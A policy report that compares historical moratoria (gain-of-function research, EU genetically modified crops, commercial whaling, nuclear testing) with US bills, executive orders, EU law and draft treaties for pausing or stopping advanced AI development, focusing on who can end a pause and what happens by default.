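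The procedure that replaced the pause required the health department to review certain projects before funding them. It covered any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease, whereas the pause had covered only three groups of viruses. The department reviewed only a handful of projects in the first five years.

Universities had prepared for a broader policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for suspending federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research "at least until" officials completed a new policy, which was due within 120 days. In September, Reason (2025) reported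 that the deadline had passed without a policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky work on viruses.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July, 441 days after the order, and didn't end the suspension. It permanently bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may still fund projects that might turn out to be dangerous, but only after an independent body has confirmed that they do not meet the definition of such research. The suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance.

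The text gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance is due on either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, uses the shorter period and keeps all flagged projects paused in the meantime. Even if every agency meets the November deadline, a suspension expected to last four months will have lasted more than 18 months.

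Each round has also left more oversight in place. The 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses, whereas the 2026 policy covers any biological agent, including those that harm only plants or animals. Universities that propose work covered by the policy need a review committee of at least five experts and a designated official, and must train their researchers every year. An institution that makes a false declaration can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories remain largely outside these rules, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop their work.

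### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops without enacting a moratorium. Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to one member state and the others could object. If the states couldn't settle the matter by a qualified majority, a weighted vote in which larger states count for more, the European Commission had to decide. After an approval in October 1998, the applications stalled.

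In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals of genetically modified products until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The five held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority. The approval procedure was meant to produce a decision even when ministers deadlocked, because the Commission could then approve applications on its own. But the Commission chose not to overrule so many governments, so the halt continued.

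The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed in practice from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay. Europe had already ended the moratorium by then. New rules on labelling and tracing applied from April 2004, and on 19 May the European Commission approved imports of a genetically modified sweetcorn, Bt11, after ministers had again failed to agree. It was the first approval in five years and seven months.

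The five governments got what they had asked for, and the Union now regularly approves modified crops for import as food and animal feed. But little changed for farmers in the Union, whose only commercial modified crop is MON 810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, before the halt. The Commission allowed cultivation of a starch potato in 2010, but its developer, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States.

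In 2015 the European Union let member states ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops on their territory without having to prove a new danger, and 17 countries promptly did so on all or nearly all of their land. In December 2025 negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt some gene-edited plants from most of the rules. The European moratorium was fairly easy to end legally, but the industry that had left didn't return when it ended.

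### Commercial whaling

Governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to conserve whale stocks so that the industry could continue. The commission sets catch limits in a Schedule attached to the treaty, and changing the Schedule requires the support of three quarters of the members voting yes or no. By 1982 many stocks had collapsed, and several countries with no whaling fleet had joined. That July the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, one vote more than the 24 required.

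The commission's members described the measure as provisional. The commission was to keep it under review, assess its effects by 1990 and "consider" setting other limits. But the zero limit applied to the first season "and thereafter", so it would stay in place unless the members ended it with a new three-quarters vote.

The scientific part of the review went ahead, and the commission's scientists designed a cautious formula for calculating how many whales could be killed. *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that a compromise at that year's meeting kept the ban but seemed to bring the return of hunting closer, perhaps for minke whales from the following April. The commission declined to adopt the formula in 1993, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. In 1994 it accepted the formula but insisted on an inspection system before using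 it, and its members never agreed on one.

This demand was reasonable, because Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they had reported. It also let opponents of whaling keep the ban by rejecting each proposed system. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) records that members at the 1998 meeting kept the zero limits and moved the dates in the accompanying tables forward to the next season.

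The effect of the voting rule was clearest in 2006, when the commission voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force, and lifting the ban would have taken 49 votes at that turnout. In 2018 Japan proposed new catch limits and an easier voting rule, and lost 41 to 27.

Countries that wanted to hunt whales therefore looked for ways around the ban. A member can exempt itself from a change to the Schedule by objecting in time, and the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* lists objections from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988, under threat of losing fishing rights in American waters. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

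Iceland, which hadn't objected to the whaling moratorium, left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to hunt. Japan continued to kill whales under scientific research permits until it left the commission in June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day but stopped hunting in the Antarctic. The moratorium has now lasted more than 40 years, and the commission, which was founded to manage the whaling industry, spends most of its time on conservation.

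### Nuclear testing

The halt in nuclear testing was the easiest of the five to break. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put strong political pressure on the United States to follow, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, and to renew the suspension each year if the talks made progress and inspections were working. Britain made a similar offer.

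Each side hurried to finish its tests first. The United States held 37 in Nevada in the seven weeks before talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union held two more in early November. An official American history, in the nuclear archive of the human rights organisation ICAAD, calls what followed an "unpoliced moratorium". The negotiators never agreed on inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspections would lead to spying and reveal how much they had exaggerated their number of usable weapons.

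Eisenhower extended his suspension of nuclear tests only to the end of 1959. He then declared the United States free to resume, promising only to announce any tests in advance. The Soviet government had said it wouldn't test unless the West did. From January 1960, the halt therefore depended on both governments still thinking it worthwhile, and either could end it without anyone's consent. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first nuclear bomb that February.

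On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it did, ending a halt of 34 months. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful ever tested.

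A series on that scale takes long preparation. In the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American intelligence official estimates that the Soviet Union had been organising it since the spring of 1961 and that design work must have continued at full speed since 1958. The halt covered only explosions, so it allowed all of this. American weapons scientists kept working too, and Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments with yields so tiny that Eisenhower didn't count them as tests.

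When the halt ended, both sides drew on the preparations they had made. The nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958, the busy year before the halt, and 178 in 1962, still the record for a single year. Distrust also made another informal halt harder to arrange. In a letter listed in the U.S. State Department's *October 1961*, Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that month to oppose any return to a moratorium without controls.

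Yet the collapse helped to produce a more durable agreement, the 1963 treaty that ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public alarm about fallout with pushing governments into it. The three countries could still test underground, where inspection had been hardest to agree on.

### What separated the cases

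The table sets out the five histories, with the two American halts on gain-of-function research in separate rows.

| Halt | Announced length | Actual length | Who could lift it | If nobody acted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No end date; meeting due in early 1975 | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the NIH guidelines | The scientists themselves, then NIH | It continued for as long as scientists complied | Guidelines and local biosafety committees |
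| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Under a year | 38 months | The US executive branch | It continued | Review before funding |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days | More than 14 months before the policy appeared, and still in force afterwards | The US executive branch | It continues | A permanent funding ban, a national review body and new university committees |
| European crops, 1998 | Until new labelling and tracing rules | 5 years 7 months | The European Commission | Applications stayed undecided | Labelling rules and national bans on cultivation |
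| Commercial whaling, 1982 | No end date; review by 1990 | More than 40 years, still in force | Three quarters of the members voting | Limits stay at zero | A mainly conservationist commission, with some whaling outside its control |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | 34 months | Any participant alone | From 1960, no commitment beyond what each government chose | Negotiations that led to a partial ban |

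Five cases chosen by hand can't show how often moratoria end on time. These are famous partly because something went unusually well or badly, and historians rarely write about suspensions that expired quietly. Three of the five concern biology, where experts had long experience of laboratory safety. None involved a technology that was improving as fast as AI or that hundreds of millions of people already used. The whaling ban, for example, never had to tighten to keep its original effect, because the cost of catching a whale doesn't fall by two-thirds every year.

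With that caution, the default seems to matter less than one might expect. Almost all of these halts, including the ones that ended, would have continued if no one had acted. The default mattered most when many parties had to agree to end the halt. One administration could end the American funding pause by finishing a document, and the Commission could restart European approvals without a majority of ministers, but ending the whaling ban needs three quarters of the voting members.

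If the 1982 amendment had set the limits at zero for only five seasons, supporters would have needed three quarters of the votes to renew the ban, rather than opponents needing three quarters to lift it. In 2006 supporters had less than half. But the three-quarters rule only partly explains why the ban has lasted. A clear majority wanted to keep it in 2018, so it would have survived a simple majority vote that year too. An international cap on AI could also be hard to lift if it had no expiry date and lifting it required broad agreement. It would become harder to lift as members built their policies around it.

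At Asilomar, the meeting date that Berg and his colleagues set in advance may have mattered as much as their expertise, because it forced a decision while the halt was still new. Supporters of a pause often cite Asilomar as proof that a small group of experts can stop and restart their own field. The biologists did have advantages, since they knew one another, wanted to get back to work and could test the hazard in a secure laboratory. But flu researchers were also a small group, and their 60-day pause lasted a year. In Cambridge, people from outside the field settled the question in about seven months.

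Commercial interests affected each moratorium differently. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, was founded in 1976, and the prospect of making medicines such as insulin from modified bacteria gave NIH a strong reason to loosen its guidelines. European seed companies wanted approvals just as much, but many shoppers and supermarkets didn't want genetically modified crops. Most countries that voted on whaling had no whalers to protect, and those that did objected, left the International Whaling Commission or hunted under research permits. AI companies have far more money and customers than the whaling fleets had in 1982, so an AI moratorium is less likely to last 40 years just because no one pushes to end it. Companies and governments would also have a stronger motive to evade it.

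Better verification alone might not have saved the test moratorium. The Soviet Union announced that it was resuming, and everybody could detect the explosions that followed. Other governments couldn't see the three years of design work and the months of preparation, most of which the halt allowed. A cap on training runs would leave a similar gap if a follower could keep adding chips while the cap held, as in Gan's model. A short halt would leave less time for such preparation.

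## Domestic law: how a pause begins and ends

A government can pause domestic AI development through anything from a voluntary promise to legislation. As with the moratoria on whaling and virus research, the form it chooses largely determines who can end the pause and what happens if nobody acts.

| Legal form | Who can start it | Who can end it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, using powers from the Constitution or a statute | The same president or any successor | It continues |
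| Export-control directive | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | It continues |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the president's signature | A later statute, or an expiry clause | It continues unless it has an expiry clause |
| Agency licence | The legislature, by requiring a licence | The agency, one model at a time | The developer has to wait |
| Permit freeze | A council, a state or a federal agency | The same body, or a court | It continues until its end date, if it has one |
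| Voluntary accord | The companies that sign | Any of those companies alone | It lasts as long as they keep to it |

Drafters can change some of these defaults. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

### Orders that the next president can cancel

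A president can issue an order quickly, but it needs a legal basis. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed it. An order simply telling private companies to stop training models would probably meet the same objection. Presidents therefore rely on existing laws about defence production or exports.

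Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's Commerce Department had published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, earlier that month. Trump's Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying.

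A new president from the other party ended both measures. Neither was a pause, but a pause by executive order would be at least as vulnerable to reversal, because the companies it stopped would press every candidate to end it.

Lobbying can also loosen an executive measure without a change of president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of both parties now want to write limits on chip sales into statute so that officials couldn't relax them alone.

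Biden's order had some lasting effect. His administration had set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Trump's officials renamed the institute in 2025 but kept the agreements. The law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that OpenAI's decision to delay a model at the government's request in June 2026 was based on these agreements.

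Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It gives officials no new power to stop anything, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance (official approval in advance). The government could still use other laws, and about a week later an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The directive is unpublished, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review, so a company in that position has little choice but to satisfy the department.

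Executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside audits but, according to Perez, does not mention halting an AI system.

### Until a new department is ready

Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence could supervise it. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and the threshold could change each year. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

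The largest existing models already exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, so some companies couldn't build a same-sized replacement for a model they now sell. Updating the threshold every year would keep it from becoming badly outdated, though better algorithms would still improve the permitted systems between updates.

Sanders and Casar write in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the pause would last until the department is "up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes". An agency can open long before it has rules, and it can publish rules long before it has the staff to review a model. The summary gives no deadline for these steps and names no one to certify that the department is ready.

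If the Senate refused to confirm a secretary, or Congress provided no money, the pause would continue without anyone voting to extend it. The Merit Systems Protection Board, a smaller body that hears appeals from federal employees, for example, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. A court can order an agency to issue a rule that the law requires, but it can't make a president nominate anyone.

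Even a willing government would need time to set up a new department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main rule on mortgage lending in January 2013. In between, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any director unless Congress weakened the bureau, and without a director it couldn't supervise payday lenders and other nonbank companies. The delay helped those companies, whereas a delay under the Sanders and Casar bill would hurt AI companies. They would want a working department quickly, while some supporters of the pause would have reason to hold it up.

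Congress has used this kind of pressure before. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, companies could no longer put the remaining kinds of waste in landfills. Industry needed the standards, and the agency issued the last of them on the day they were due. However, the agency already had staff and experience, and the law set deadlines.

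The same pressure could produce a department that exists mainly on paper. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary, publish a few pages of rules and approve every model submitted. Opponents might sue, but by then companies could have begun new training runs. If a court struck the rules down, it might also have to decide whether the pause was back in force.

A more careful clause could list what the rules must contain and have an independent board certify them. The bill already provides for a board of expert advisers, which could certify the rules if Congress gave it that power. The clause could also end the pause after, say, 18 months unless Congress voted to continue it.

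Developers wouldn't regain their earlier freedom when the pause ended. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The permanent ban would also remain, and its scope depends on how the bill defines the banned systems. Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Crowell & Moring lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria, and AI companies say their present models already do this. Depending on how the bill combines these criteria, the ban might cover many of the systems that ending the pause was meant to allow.

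The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A government can lift a pause, but once every copy of a model is destroyed, the only way to recover it is to train it again.

A president could also end a statutory pause in practice by not enforcing it. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction for about a year until a deal was complete. Apple and Google had removed the app from their American stores but restored it within a month. AI executives who risked 20 years in prison might be more cautious than Apple and Google were, since a later administration could still prosecute them.

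### Powers to stop one developer or one system

Other bills would let an official halt work at a single company. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover internal development and use as well as public release.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require actual harm before anyone could order a stop. Large developers would have to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular use or shut the system down. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. According to Perez, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request wouldn't suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to decide,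 and the company could then go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The bill would require the company to preserve the model's parameters and records, so a restart would be technically possible. But the order would have no time limit, and the bill has no terms for a restart. The system would stay off unless the secretary or a court intervened.

The European Union already has some powers of this kind. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 applies only to the European market, so the Commission couldn't use it to stop a company from training a successor. Before acting, the Commission may open talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the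 risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press it.

These gaps are common. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

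- the EU AI Act;
- California's AI Transparency Act;
- two sets of Chinese rules, on generative AI and on humanlike chatbots;
- two Korean framework acts;
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

Only the European act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. Most of the others allow a service to be suspended, while California's in certain cases requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence to use a system. Perez did not find a full account in any of the forty of who may authorise a return to service and on what evidence.

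The count of seven out of forty slightly understates how common binding requirements are, because thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, which aim mainly to protect users in distress. Without those laws, the count is seven out of 27. The finding about resumption is the same either way.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80%. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle but somebody lacked the means, which in 506 cases meant legal authority. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the missing means was technology in 30 of 35 such cases. The totals depend partly on Perez's decision to treat most deepfakes as a legal problem, and he warns that the models agreed least often on how autonomous a system was. If the result for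 agents holds up, a law that only allows an official to order a stop may not be enough for the systems that worry people most.

Perez proposes that every emergency stop order should expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, so that a stop doesn't continue through neglect. The order would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the developer has met them. But the developer usually holds most of the evidence, and an uncooperative company might wait for the order to lapse. Perez would therefore give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see that evidence.

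### Do sunset clauses end things?

A sunset clause applies the same idea to a whole statute. In "Temporary Legislation" (2007), the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that such clauses suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act early and decide again when they know more. The clauses also make a law's supporters gather the votes to renew it, as an expiry date on the whaling ban would have done. Gersen didn't assume that temporary laws are short-lived, and some have lasted a long time.

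Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 permanent in 2006. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 went through Parliament in days, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from taxing internet access, in a law its supporters called a moratorium, and in 2016 it made the bar permanent.

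But some temporary laws do end. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired after ten years, in September 2004, because Congress didn't renew it. The PATRIOT Act's last two temporary surveillance provisions lapsed in March 2020.

A ban on new oil drilling off most of the American coast lasted 27 years, even though rich oil companies wanted it to end. From 1981, Congress renewed parts of it every year by forbidding the government to spend money on leasing the seabed. Renewal was easy because the ban was a few lines in a spending bill that Congress had to pass anyway. The ban lapsed in 2008, after petrol prices had risen sharply and George W. Bush had lifted a separate presidential ban.

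These are well-known examples, so they can't show how often measures with expiry dates are renewed. They do suggest that an expiry date matters less when Congress can renew a measure as part of a larger bill. A vote on the pause alone would be a better test of whether people still want it. Congress could not copy the drilling ban exactly, because a company doesn't need federal money to train a model.

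If a law forbids training without a licence, its sunset clause also has to end that ban along with the licensing agency. If only the agency expires, nobody can grant a licence and the pause becomes permanent. S. 2938, a Senate bill of September 2025, would end a federal AI programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Congress Docket notes that the bill covers systems above 10²⁶ operations and that the Secretary of Energy could redefine them only by a rule that Congress approved. This keeps elected politicians in charge of the threshold, but if they are slow to vote, it might stay unchanged for years while algorithms improve.

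### Building freezes and Tahoe-Sierra

Local governments have more experience than national governments in pausing an activity while they write rules for it. In California, a city that wants to block development while it revises its plans can pass an emergency ordinance by a four-fifths vote. The ordinance lasts 45 days, and the city can extend it twice by the same vote, to a total of two years. The city then has to decide on its new plans or let building resume.

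The US Supreme Court considered a longer halt in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Starting in 1981, the agency that plans development around Lake Tahoe used two successive moratoria to stop nearly all building on sensitive land for a total of 32 months while it wrote a new regional plan. Landowners argued that the agency had deprived them of all use of their land and so owed them compensation, which the Constitution requires when government takes private property.

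The Court ruled against them six to three. It held that a temporary halt isn't automatically a taking, and that judges should weigh the circumstances of each case, including the economic loss and what owners could reasonably have expected. The majority reasoned that land recovers its value when a halt ends, and feared that planners who had to pay for every delay would rush their decisions. But it thought a moratorium of more than a year deserved special scepticism.

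In his dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist counted almost six years without building, because a court had blocked the new plan as soon as the agency adopted it. He objected that the outcome now depended on whether a government called its ban temporary.

Unlike the Tahoe landowners, AI developers could show a loss that would outlast the pause, because chips lose much of their value in a few years and a model can become outdated sooner. But most pause proposals would let companies keep using their chips to run existing models, and courts have generally given governments more freedom to restrict commercial goods than land. The need to pay compensation therefore probably wouldn't stop Congress from pausing large training runs for a year or two. It could become a serious obstacle if Congress kept extending the pause or ordered companies to destroy models that were legal when they built them.

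*Tahoe-Sierra* applies more directly to freezes on data centres. Landes cites a count, reported by Tom's Hardware, of about 45 local data-centre measures on ballots in November 2026. By that count, voters passed about 33 restrictive measures, while Crowell & Moring puts the figure at more than 40. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A council could therefore lift its freeze once a company agreed to pay for a new power line, even if AI had become no safer.

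Texas has paused data-centre permits pending audits. Officials can finish an audit, but a government may keep a freeze in place after it has the information it wanted, or end it for other reasons. The Biden administration paused approvals of new natural gas exports in January 2024 while it studied their effects. A federal judge blocked the pause in July, the Energy Department published its study in December, and on his first day in office Trump ordered officials to resume approvals.

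Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he introduced in March 2026, would be much harder to end. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nobody could build or upgrade a large AI data centre until Congress had passed laws on AI safety reviews, worker protection, community approval and the environment. Congress can already end any moratorium by passing a law, so this condition doesn't make this one easier to end. If the two chambers agreed on safety but not on labour law, the moratorium would continue. The bill would also let the Energy Department inspect data centres and demand records.

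### The bills in the next Congress

All these bills were still pending in early December 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

| Bill | What it would stop | What would start the stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Superintelligence permanently, and other systems above 10²⁵ operations temporarily | The law itself | In committee in both chambers |
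| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | One company's work on a model | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A co-author is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | One running system | A defined incident | Referred to a House subcommittee in July |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Building or upgrading large AI data centres | The law itself | In committee |

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight of AI. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

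A general pause is therefore unlikely to become law before the next presidential term begins in January 2029. The *Los Angeles Times* gave the Sanders and Casar bill "long odds" when its sponsors unveiled it, though that was before the election. The bill has since influenced other proposals. Representative Ro Khanna plans one that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until several federal safeguards are in place, Crowell & Moring reports. This too would be a ban with an "until" clause, and how long the ban lasted would depend on who decides whether the safeguards are in place.

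Powers to stop a single model have wider support. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, plans to keep pressing for it. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, now helps lead a new House AI safety group of more than two dozen members. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in force and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

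## Treaties: expiry, withdrawal and relaxation

Congress can repeal its own moratorium without other governments' consent, but a government that has agreed with others to cap AI training may need their consent to lift the cap, or may have to give notice and wait. Once one government leaves, the others have less reason to keep to the cap.

### Treaties with no exit clause

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in January 1980, sets out the general rules. China has joined it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat most of its rules as binding custom.

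Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice, according to the text published by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African governments that advises on international law.

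If an AI cap had no exit clause, its members could argue for years about whether they were allowed to leave. A government that wanted to leave would point out that everyone had called the cap temporary, and the others would reply that a treaty to prevent human extinction isn't meant to let members leave at will. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) describes a presumption against partial exit, so a government that objected only to the limits on research probably couldn't drop those and keep the rest.

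As a last resort, a state can invoke Article 62 to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Courts rarely accept this argument. Hungary used it to try to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing the end of communism and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1997, partly because the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen.

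*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful after the Danube case, because the drafters of such a treaty will have foreseen this danger. Governments that want to be able to leave should therefore include an exit clause in the treaty.

### A draft agreement with no end date

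Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues wrote a much more detailed draft in 2025, with the United States and China as its first leaders. Its main limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
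| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training below 10²² | Free |
| Further training of older models | Prohibited above 10²³ |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in declared and monitored sites, within 120 days |
| Research into better training methods, training spread over many sites, or better AI chips | Prohibited or monitored, depending on the topic |

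The cap is a tenth of the European threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring would therefore take a very long time to break the cap. The research limits would also forbid members to fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

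The agreement would have unlimited duration. In the paper that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift the restrictions. Researchers would need a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and experts would have to agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the next systems would also have to be in place. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

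The draft articles contain none of these conditions. They provide for a review conference every three years, but the limits continue if the conference decides nothing. An executive council must approve permanent changes to the cap. It starts with only the United States and China as members and acts by consensus, so either country alone could keep the cap in place. By contrast, opponents of lifting the whaling moratorium need more than a quarter of the votes. The head of the technical body could exempt activities such as medical AI, but either country could veto these exemptions too.

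A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over or disable all its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or air strikes if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

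Some treaties continue to bind members after they leave. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, but it doesn't require that state to dismantle an industry. A small country might comply with such a requirement under pressure, but the United States or China would probably keep its chips, and nobody could take them without risking a war. Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters. These would make the threat of enforcement more credible, but they would also give each government a new reason not to sign.

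### What happened to four arms treaties

States have agreed to cap powerful technologies before, with very different exit terms.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To 31 December 1936, and beyond unless a party gave notice | Two years, ending it for everyone | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and it ended on 31 December 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months | Members made it indefinite in 1995 |
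| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in June 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | It expired in February 2026 |

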